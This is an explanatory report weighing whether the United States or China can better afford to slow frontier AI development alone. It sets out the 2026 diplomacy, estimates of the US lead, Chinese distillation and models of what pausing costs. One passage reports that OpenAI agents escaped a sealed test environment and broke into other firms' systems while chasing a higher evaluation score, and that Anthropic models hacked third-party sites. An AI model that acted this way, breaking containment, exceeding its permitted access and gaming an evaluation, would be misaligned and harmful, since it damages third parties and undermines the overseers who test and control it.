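# Whether the leading or the lagging state can better afford unilateral AI restraint

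## The question, the two states and the events of 2026

Unilateral AI restraint is a state's decision to slow or limit its own development of artificial intelligence without a binding promise that its rival will do the same. Discussion of it centres on the United States and China. The United States currently has the most capable AI systems, so it is the leading state, or leader. China is the lagging state, or laggard, which is behind but close enough to compete. The lead is the number of months China would need, at its present pace, to match what the United States has now.

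Slowing first is risky for either country, though in different ways. A leader that pauses loses part of its lead. If the lead were eight months (a number for illustration only) and the leader stopped for five while the laggard carried on, three months would remain. If the leader stopped for a year, it would fall behind. A laggard that pauses gives up its chance to catch up, perhaps for good if the leader keeps accelerating. It may not even get credit for the sacrifice, because officials in the leading country can always say that a state short of advanced chips had little choice. It is not obvious which country starts from the better position.

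### Bearing the cost and being believed

The word "afford" is part of the difficulty. Materially, a state can afford restraint if it could live with the result should its rival ignore the gesture and press on. Separately, it needs its rival to believe that the restraint is real and the aims behind it are peaceful. A country far ahead might easily bear a short pause, but its rival might dismiss the pause for that very reason. A pause would be more convincing from a country barely ahead, though its own generals might refuse to accept the sacrifice. Belief also affects the material side, because the state that paused first stops losing ground if its rival is convinced and slows down too.

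In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. The US government might limit chip exports and push its AI companies to move faster purely out of caution. Chinese officials, who cannot know the motive, might conclude that the Americans are preparing to dominate them and speed up China's own AI development. Both countries could end up worse off although neither wanted to harm the other.

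Reassurance is the attempt to break out of this by acting in ways that should convince a rival that one does not intend to exploit or harm it. Promises alone do little, since a government with bad intentions can make them too. Theorists therefore look for costly signals, which are evidence of benign aims because a hostile state would be less willing to send them. In their models, a benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting the other side, and a hostile state prefers to exploit. An observer learns little from an act that hurts both kinds of state equally. Scrapping weapons that are useful only for invasion is a better signal, because only a state that planned to invade loses much by it.

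Restraint is forced when a state lacks the means to do more. Forced restraint reveals little about a state's aims, since a hostile government and a benign one would behave the same way without chips. Laggards are the states mostly suspected of it, and a later section considers how much that suspicion should count against them.

During the Cold War, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), a way for one side to begin showing restraint without risking everything on a single concession. That side announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule, and invites a response without making the concession depend on one. If the rival reciprocates, the next concession is larger. Each step has to be small enough that the side taking it could still defend itself if the rival took advantage. The rival also has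 to be able to see that the concession happened, which is a serious obstacle for AI. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark pointed out that a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo.

### Forms of restraint

How much a state risks depends on what it stops doing. A pause is a temporary stop to training more capable frontier models, which are the most advanced AI systems of the day. If the lagging state continues at the same speed, the leading state loses a month of its lead for every month it pauses.

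Pacing, the word that caught on in the 2026 debate, means deliberately slowing frontier development without stopping it. If the two countries had been advancing at the same rate, a leader that drops to half speed loses about half a month of lead per month, so it can sustain pacing for twice as long as a full stop. But pacing is harder to recognise from outside. An inspector can in principle check that a data centre is idle, but checking that a company has slowed down requires some idea of how fast it would otherwise have gone.

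A developer can also finish a model and withhold it from everyone or only from some customers. The developer loses revenue and the wider economy loses the use of the model, but the developer can still use it internally, including to build the next model, so its lead in the laboratory need not shrink. Withholding a release therefore concedes little to a rival, and it may not look like a concession if the rival's own citizens are the people shut out.

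A state could limit one kind of research and leave the rest alone. The obvious candidate in 2026 is automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of developing other AI systems. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs and builds its own successor without human help. How far such a limit would set a state back depends on how much of its future progress would have come from automated research. Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It added that this second figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if the real gain is much smaller, a ban on automated research could set a leader back far more than its narrow wording suggests, perhaps nearly as much as a pause would.

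A company can take any of these steps alone, but that doesn't mean its country is exercising restraint. Favaro and Clark wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change who the front-runner is. Several American companies compete at or near the frontier, so the new front-runner would probably be American too. The national lead would shrink by much only if the government bound all the leading labs or they stopped together.

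### How the question became practical in 2026

In May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. The dialogue was to be the first of its kind under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026).

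Anthropic published its report on 4 June, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. The company said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that society and safety research could keep up. It expected to slow or pause its own work if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that outsiders could verify. Well-resourced labs in several countries would have to stop on the same terms and be able to check one another. The pause would also need an agreed trigger, an agreed way of lifting it and somebody to settle disputes. Anthropic worried that anything less might let the least cautious developers catch up. It was offering conditional restraint, and its report is fairly unenthusiastic about unilateral restraint.

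OpenAI followed within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could, among other things, coordinate a slowdown in frontier development when needed, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported.

On 12 June the US government itself restricted access to two American models, for different reasons. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, anywhere in the world, could access its Mythos and Fable models. The law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export controls unprecedented and notes that the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for all customers, according to Bloomberg's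 *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's timeline (2026) shows that the department withdrew the order on 30 June.

The episode shows that the US government can take a frontier model off the market almost overnight. It is weak evidence that the government is willing to slow AI development, since the order restricted who could use the models but not the training of new ones. It also left Chinese models facing fewer restrictions inside the United States than American models. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, reports in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the administration had built up an unpublished, in effect compulsory, licensing system for American frontier models, while exempting Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

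On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had escaped a sealed test environment onto the internet and broken into the systems of at least two other firms, Modal Labs and Hugging Face. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Anthropic also disclosed in July that internal models had hacked third-party sites. According to the Center for American Progress, both companies stopped training their new models, then largely restarted after strengthening their safeguards. These pauses were brief and made for repairs, so they are a poor guide to how much a long stop would set back a country competing with another.

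On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of the leading labs published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories, who included senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that ever becomes necessary. By September the statement had more than 1,300 signatures, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it. The signatories wanted international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not say how the pacing should work. Nor did they ask the United States to slow down immediately or alone, though people on both sides of the argument have since treated the statement as if it settled more than it did.

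Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the administration's position on pausing at a public event on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress offered two interpretations. If the administration objects because China would not join a pause, Chinese cooperation could change the American position. Alternatively, the administration had already decided against pausing, and China was the most convenient justification. Bessent's later statements fit the second interpretation at least as well as the first.

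Trump and Xi met again in Washington in late September. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named using Trump's preferred term for AI, on risks and benefits, with a meeting due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese statement confirmed the channel and the November dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). None of the outcomes in either account concerns the speed of development. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails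 because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two governments expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The plan included no commitment to slow AI development (ChinaTechNews.com, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

The third meeting of the year took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted about an hour. According to the American account, its main result for AI was an understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use the technology, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. Bessent announced this on television the next day (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In the Xinhua report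 in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but the report does not mention an agreement on military AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. It would in any case restrict only one use of AI, not the training of stronger models.

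The two states kept competing around the time of the meeting. A US rule further restricting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the two presidents met, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026). Trump opposed global AI regulation at the gathering in Shenzhen, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In the interview in which he announced the military understanding, Bessent said that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

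As of 5 December 2026, neither government has adopted a unilateral pause, and the two have not agreed on a joint one. Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

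## What the leading state gives up by pausing

A pause costs the leader time, so the simplest way to price it is to treat the lead as a stock of months. Suppose the leader is g months ahead and stops for P months, while the follower carries on at a fraction s of its normal pace. When the leader starts again, its remaining lead is

g − sP

As an illustration, a leader that is seven months ahead and pauses for six keeps a one-month lead if the follower doesn't slow at all (s = 1), and a four-month lead if the follower drops to half speed (s = 0.5). The longest pause the leader can take before the follower draws level is the lead (g) divided by s, which is seven months if the follower stays at full speed and fourteen if it drops to half speed.

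The leader controls only one of the three quantities, P. Analysts' 2026 estimates of g ranged from six weeks to eleven months, depending on what they counted, and nobody has measured s.

The formula also assumes that the leader resumes exactly where it stopped, which is probably too pessimistic. American companies could keep building data centres during a pause in training, and would then restart with more chips and make up some of the lost time.

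### How large the lead is

One of the best-known measures of the American lead is also the one that makes it look smallest. *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index, put the top American model 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one in March 2026 and called the gap "effectively closed". The figure comes from Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote between competing models' answers. The top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the top Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 rating points, according to *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026).

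Arena's ratings resemble chess ratings, and on a chess scale a 39-point advantage means winning about 56% of the votes. Expressing the gap as 2.7% is harder to interpret because the scale's zero is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's rating would reduce that figure to 1.6% without changing any of the comparisons. Stanford HAI also cautioned that a model's standing on Arena may partly reflect adaptation to the platform. A gap in votes can't go into the formula because it doesn't show how long the follower would need to close it.

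Later percentages have the same problem. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, Bloomberg's figure was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The steady fall is evidence that Chinese models were catching up on whatever Bloomberg's series tracks. But Stanford's series is a different one, so it would be a mistake to combine them and conclude that the gap rose from 2.7% in March to 9% in May and then fell to 3%.

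Estimates in months are more useful here. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and measures how long ago an American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. Since 2023 this lag has averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. The example above uses that average, though the data stop at the end of 2025.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) estimated that in spring 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, was about eight months behind the best US models. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of only two months. Most of the difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, a software test that CAISI had built and kept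 private, the scores were 44% and 78%. Public benchmarks are easier to train for, and the best models are already near the maximum score on some of them, which leaves little room for their scores to differ. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, but it committed to its benchmarks in advance, and its estimate is close to Epoch AI's.

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. It beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month gap between US and Chinese AI, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

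In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 lagged by about 1.5 months on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, but by 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score. Comparing the two countries' long-run ECI trends gave a lag of about six months. The Artificial Analysis index puts 58% of its weight on agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. The ECI accounts for the difficulty of each benchmark, and on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind an OpenAI model released seven months earlier.

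Kimi K3 was weaker still at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports tests by the British and American governments in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so on 20 tasks on average. Whether China has caught up therefore depends on which capability is measured, and cyber capability matters more than web design to a government worried about losing a military or intelligence advantage.

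Even on cyber, though, the lag has shrunk. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, were four to seven months behind the closed frontier. Through most of 2025, the lag for open-weight models was six to ten months.

#### Looking backward and looking forward

Nearly all of these lags measure the age of the American model that the best Chinese model now equals. A leading state considering a pause needs to know how long China would take to reach what the United States has today. The two figures are equal if both countries advance at the same steady rate, but they differ when the leader makes a sudden jump.

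The number of months a follower trails by can differ from the number it needs to close the gap. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. The frontier must therefore have gained those eight points in about four months. Epoch AI puts the frontier's usual rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year. If open-weight models advance at that rate, they need about seven months to cover the eight points.

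The largest jump in this period came from Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released to a limited group in April. Kimi K3 fell far short of that level, so Mythos Preview did not affect Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its release, depending on whether the estimate extends Moonshot's trend or China's as a whole. Part of that time had passed by July, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. If the United States had paused that day, China would have needed roughly another five to eight months to match Mythos Preview. Forecasters at Sentinel gave a 73% chance that a Chinese model would reach an ECI score of 160, about the level of Fable 5, by March 2027, which fits that range fairly well.

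Unreleased models add to the American lead, though outsiders can't tell by how much. Anthropic's staff got access to a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the April release. In July scaling01 suspected that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models because of the uncertain legal situation, and expected their next releases to end talk of China having caught up. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, but if American labs spend longer on safety testing, as scaling01 believes, comparisons of released models understate the American lead.

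#### The lead in computing power

The United States leads China by more in computing power than in models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the United States had ten times as much computing power, which it equated with a lead of one to two years. Chinese models trail by less than that, partly because Chinese labs have worked around the shortage by using smuggled chips, renting chips abroad and learning techniques from American labs.

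A pause in training need not shrink the lead in computing power, because the chips stay in the data centre, but chip exports can. The same essay cites projections by the Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, in which large-scale sales to China would reduce the American advantage to about two to one. If lead time grows with the logarithm of computing power, going from ten to one down to two to one would shorten the lead by eight to seventeen months, more than a six-month pause would. Restraint that causes delay can use up the lead, but restraint that only adds expense hardly affects it. Astral Codex Ten estimated that the safety laws then under discussion would add 1% or 2% to the cost of a training run, which would take the ratio from 10 to about 9.8.

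#### The sum with published estimates

The table repeats the calculation for a six-month pause, using the 2026 estimates and Epoch AI's longer average. A negative number means China would be ahead when the United States resumed.

| Estimate of the lead | g, in months | Left if s = 1 | Left if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index (scaling01) | 1.5 | −4.5 | −1.5 |
| Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University (China Daily) | 2 to 3 | −4 to −3 | −1 to 0 |
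| Kimi K3 on the ECI (scaling01) | 4.4 to 5.3 | −1.6 to −0.7 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Time to match Mythos Preview, from its release (scaling01) | 8.6 to 11 | 2.6 to 5 | 5.6 to 8 |

The top rows deserve less weight because they rest on released models and on tests where Chinese labs do best, or in Zhang's case on an expert's judgement. The lower rows are closer to what a government would want to know, and more recent news is consistent with them. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. A lead of five to nine months seems a reasonable range. With such a lead, the United States could pause for three months and stay ahead even if China continued at full speed. A six-month pause would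 risk losing the lead. A year would be too long unless China slowed considerably. If the lead were eight months, China's pace would have to fall by more than a third during that year.

### How much China would slow down

China might slow because its government chose to, or because its companies could not keep up the pace without new American models to learn from. In July, Hajdari found little sign that Beijing would choose to slow. A low value of s would therefore have to come mainly from Chinese companies' dependence on American models.

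In *America First*, the newsletter author mtslive offers an argument for unilateral pacing. If Chinese labs make progress by copying American models, slowing those models alone might slow everyone, with no need for a treaty. Some of the American officials and companies who often warn that slowing down would let China overtake the United States also say that Chinese labs rely on this copying. The author calls the argument speculation and would like somebody to measure how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

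The main form of copying at issue is distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a strong model and trains another, usually smaller, model on the answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and government documents on the practice, as reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages for a model made by Alibaba. Distillation appeals to labs short of chips because they pay for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

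These documents show that distillation is widespread in China, but the two sides disagree about how much it contributes to the best Chinese models. US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies in September of distilling American models on an industrial scale, and an American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and so does Anthropic. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that the company blamed unauthorised distillation in July while calling for tighter export controls on China.

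Kimi K3 became the main test case for claims that link Chinese progress to American models. mtslive attributes such claims to Anthropic and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, among others, and is sure that Kimi K3 borrowed something. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why the model trails so badly on cyber exploits. scaling01 noticed that since the autumn of 2025 Chinese labs had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index, despite having fewer chips. Distillation could produce that pattern, but so could the ordinary advantage of following a leader who has already shown which approaches work, or a decision by Chinese labs to train hard for the abilities the index covers.

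The best direct evidence that cutting off American outputs slows Chinese labs came in November. OpenAI and Anthropic had been strengthening their defences against distillation. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, missed its planned release of GLM-5.5 that month, partly because of those defences, according to a person familiar with the matter quoted in a Reuters report, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). The company then hoped to release the model by the end of the year, until new chip restrictions threatened a further delay. This suggests a setback of a month or two for one model, and the evidence comes from one anonymous source. Z.ai also released a smaller update, GLM-5.4, in the same week.

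After OpenAI and Anthropic shut Moonshot out, the company turned to distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). If only two American labs pause or block access, competitors can still distill the other labs' models.

There is also plenty of evidence that Chinese labs can innovate by themselves. mtslive points out that they pioneered several techniques now central to American models. Kimi K3 matches Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which helps researchers test ideas faster. Z.ai says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. Labs in both countries learn from each other's published research, so a pause that stopped American labs from publishing would deprive China of some methods, while American labs could still read Chinese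 papers. However, Yu Xiaohui, a former president of a government research academy, told China Daily that China still lags in original innovation, and the Tsinghua computer scientist Tang Jie said it needs more breakthroughs of its own.

#### What dependence does to the arithmetic

A follower that relies on copying would not slow down immediately if the leader paused, because American models already on sale would still be better than its own and it could keep learning from them. It would slow down as the gap closed and there was less left to copy.

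Suppose half of China's normal pace comes from copying, and that this contribution shrinks in proportion to the US lead. Starting seven months behind, China would begin at full speed and slow gradually towards half speed. After a six-month pause, the United States would have about two months of its lead left, compared with one month if China had not slowed and four if it had dropped to half speed immediately. If the pause continued, China would catch up after nearly ten months, instead of the seven it would need if it did not rely on copying. The one-half is a guess, but with other values, too, China's reliance on copying would protect the US lead least at the start of a pause and most near the end.

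Reliance on copying also limits how much the leader can lose. A lab that only copied would approach the American frontier but never pass it, because it would have no better model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 similarly warned that heavy reliance on distillation leaves developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. But Chinese labs also have their own methods, so once they had copied their way to the frontier, they could move past it at whatever pace those methods allow, which is half speed in this example. China can therefore depend heavily on American models and still overtake a United States that stops for long enough, which resolves the apparent contradiction that mtslive noticed.

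#### Slowing China by other means

Chip controls can also reduce s, but they have a different effect on what the leading state gives up by pausing. The American rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply advanced American chips to a foreign data centre that would provide Chinese firms with more than the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips (Cornelißen 2026, *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*). Chips rented in foreign data centres were reportedly crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If each release brought the same improvement as before, Moonshot would progress at most half as fast.

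Chip controls that slow China would make an American pause safer, but the pause would give up just as much of the lead. Suppose the United States is seven months ahead and the controls halve China's pace whether or not the United States pauses. After six months, the lead would be ten months without a pause and four with one, so pausing gives up six months. If China instead slows to half speed only when the United States pauses, because it depends on American models, the lead would be seven months without a pause and four with one, so pausing gives up three.

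### Pausing releases and pausing internal work

Distillation requires access to a model's outputs, which a Chinese lab can't easily get from an unreleased model. A leader that kept developing models but stopped releasing them would therefore deny the follower the best models to distill. In the running example, with China progressing at half speed, after six months the best model Americans could buy would be four months ahead of China's, and the best model inside an American lab would be ten months ahead.

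mtslive's argument should appeal most to American officials on this point, since the United States could slow the spread of new capabilities and keep its lead by halting releases while continuing development. That is not restraint in the ordinary sense. Holding back releases helps if the danger lies in what customers do with powerful models, but not if it lies in building systems that nobody can control or letting them build their successors, because that work would continue behind closed doors. A Chinese official who understood this would have good reason to see a halt in releases as a way for the United States to pull ahead.

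The leading state gives up the most if its labs stop training but keep selling access to their best models. An American lab that did this would make no progress itself and would still supply its rival with material for distillation. A government that wanted a genuine pause while giving up as little as possible would halt training and strictly control who could query the existing models. Those controls would reduce sales and shut out some legitimate users.

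### If AI speeds up AI research

Every month has counted the same so far, but that may change as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI.

Suppose first that both countries go through the same acceleration, with China a few months behind. The lead can still be measured in months, but each month brings more progress. scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks AI can complete, measured by the time a human would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a leader seven months ahead has AI that can complete tasks 3.4 times as long as its rival's AI can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks eleven times as long. Giving up six months of lead would then sacrifice a far larger advantage in capability, though the remaining month would also bring a larger advantage than a month does today.

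The acceleration might instead benefit only the leader, because it has better models and many more chips to run them on. If American research were going twice as fast as Chinese research, six months without a pause would extend the lead from seven months to thirteen. If the United States paused for those six months and China did not slow down, the lead would shrink to one month. That is the same final lead as in the original example, but the United States would have given up twelve months of lead instead of six. This would make it harder for an American government to pause when pausing might matter most.

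The follower could speed up too. If China's labs used models like Kimi K3 to improve their own research during an American pause, s could rise above 1. At s = 1.5, a six-month pause would turn a seven-month lead into a two-month deficit. It is therefore risky to plan a pause around last year's measurements of the gap, even if they were accurate.

### If the first to reach a threshold wins everything

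Some people expect AI development to reach a point where the leading developer gains a decisive and lasting advantage, for example because its systems improve themselves faster than anyone else can match. If they are right, reaching that point first is what matters.

In a winner-takes-all race with perfect information, a lead of one month would be as good as a lead of seven, so a leader seven months ahead could pause for six and still win. Real governments would be uncertain about the size of the lead, the location of the threshold and each other's speed. Suppose that the error in predicting the difference between the two arrival times is normally distributed with a standard deviation of four months. A leader seven months ahead would then reach the threshold first with a probability of about 96%. With a four-month lead the probability is 84%, and with a one-month lead it is 60%. Giving up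 the first three months of lead lowers the probability by 12 percentage points, and giving up the next three lowers it by 24. Even in a winner-takes-all race, a short pause from a comfortable lead reduces the leader's chance of winning relatively little, but each additional month reduces it by more than the month before.

Winning by a month might also be less valuable than it seems. A month would be enough if the winner could immediately prevent its rival from crossing the same threshold. But if the winner first had to build factories, deploy weapons or secure its networks, the rival might cross the threshold too before it finished.

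There may be no threshold of AI ability that suddenly confers power. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former White House official, argued that no such threshold exists and that power comes from spreading the technology through the economy. His colleague Kyle Chan said China's government is pursuing that goal and is less interested than American labs in being first to human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten describes China's strategy similarly, saying China can still win with a model one or two years behind the best if that model is already running in factories and drones.

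If a country's advantage from AI depends more on adopting models widely than on having the best one, the United States would give up less by pausing frontier training than the months lost from its lead suggest, because American companies could spend that time putting existing models to use. Halting releases would hurt the United States more than pausing training, since it would hold back adoption at home while Chinese companies continued to install the models they already have.

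## What the lagging state gives up by pausing

A lagging state that pauses adds the length of the pause to the gap. If China is g months behind and stops for P months while the United States carries on at full speed, the new gap is

g + P

A six-month pause by China would therefore widen its seven-month gap with the United States to thirteen months, whereas the United States could pause for as long and still be a month ahead. To narrow the gap to seven months again, China would have to progress faster than the United States. If it progressed 25% faster, this would take two years.

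Epoch AI's estimates of the lag go up to fourteen months, so Chinese labs have recovered from a gap that large before. Whether they could do it again depends partly on how the United States used the extra time.

### Winning the months back

A wider gap helps the lagging state by leaving it more to copy. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through both its own research and diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, 10.6% in the main example, and supplies 81% of the initial progress of a follower six months behind. At that rate, China would need about six and a half months to make up half the ground it lost in a six-month pause, assuming that it normally keeps pace with a steadily advancing United States at a gap of seven months. But the rate comes from a scenario rather than measurements, and the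 United States could lower it by withholding models and blocking distillation.

The damage from a pause would last longer if the leader's AI were speeding up the leader's research. In Gan's scenario, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months, and half of the progress comes in the last three. When the leader finished, a rival following the same path seven months behind would be about a quarter of the way along. If a pause put that rival thirteen months behind, it would have covered only 8%. Most of its gap with the leader would still come from the original seven-month lag.

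Customers may also choose the leader's products, and technical standards may form around them. Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues in Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) that Washington now wants the world to adopt its chips, models, software and standards. Cai lists a weak developer ecosystem and foreign customers' distrust among China's difficulties. The United States was the latecomer in an earlier case, 5G mobile networks. R. David Edelman told Brookings that American officials despaired at having to rely on hardware made elsewhere, despite heavy American spending on the network.

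AI models are easier to replace than mobile networks. Edelman also said that American companies privately admit to running Chinese open models they feel uncomfortable about, because these cost about 5% as much as American ones. A company that switches supplier to save money this year can switch back next year. Lock-in is probably stronger for chips, since developers write software to suit them. But China is already giving up some foreign chip customers without pausing. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported in September that Huawei could not meet demand at home.

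The lagging state could also lose talent. Edelman considers the American ability to attract the world's best researchers a major reason to bet on the United States, and a Chinese lab that stopped training frontier models would give its most ambitious staff a reason to leave. Leaving might be hard, though. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, of the Asia Society, points out that DeepSeek recruited its team from Chinese universities, helped by American policies that kept top Chinese students out. He also describes a Chinese food delivery company that unexpectedly produced a model a few months behind the American frontier, trained on 50,000 Huawei chips. If a newcomer can do that, an established lab could presumably recover from a six-month pause if its researchers stayed.

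### Whether the losing side has less to lose

In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten, a supporter of a pause says that the Chinese are losing the race, "so their incentive to pause is stronger than ours". But the supporter wants both countries to pause. If the laggard pauses alone, its incentives are different and depend heavily on how far behind it is.

Suppose that winning the race safely is worth 100 to either state, losing it safely is worth nothing, and a catastrophe is worth −100 to both. Assume also that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if both states race, 18% if only the laggard pauses, and 5% if both pause. With the four-month forecasting error used in the previous section, a laggard seven months behind has about a 4% chance of finishing first if no catastrophe happens, and a six-month pause reduces that to almost nothing. For a laggard two months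 behind, the same pause reduces the chance from 31% to 2%.

For the distant laggard, racing is then worth 80% of 4, minus 20, or −16.8. The same calculation gives the other values.

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Value to a laggard 7 months behind | Value to a laggard 2 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 20% | −16.8 | 4.8 |
| The laggard alone pauses for six months | 18% | −18.0 | −16.4 |
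| Both pause, then resume with the same gap | 5% | −1.2 | 24.5 |
| Both stop for good and share the benefits equally | 5% | 42.5 | 42.5 |

The distant laggard has little hope of winning, so it gives up only 1.2 points by pausing alone, while the close laggard gives up about 21. The distant laggard would come out ahead by pausing if it thought a catastrophe more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. The close laggard would have to think it almost 12 times as bad.

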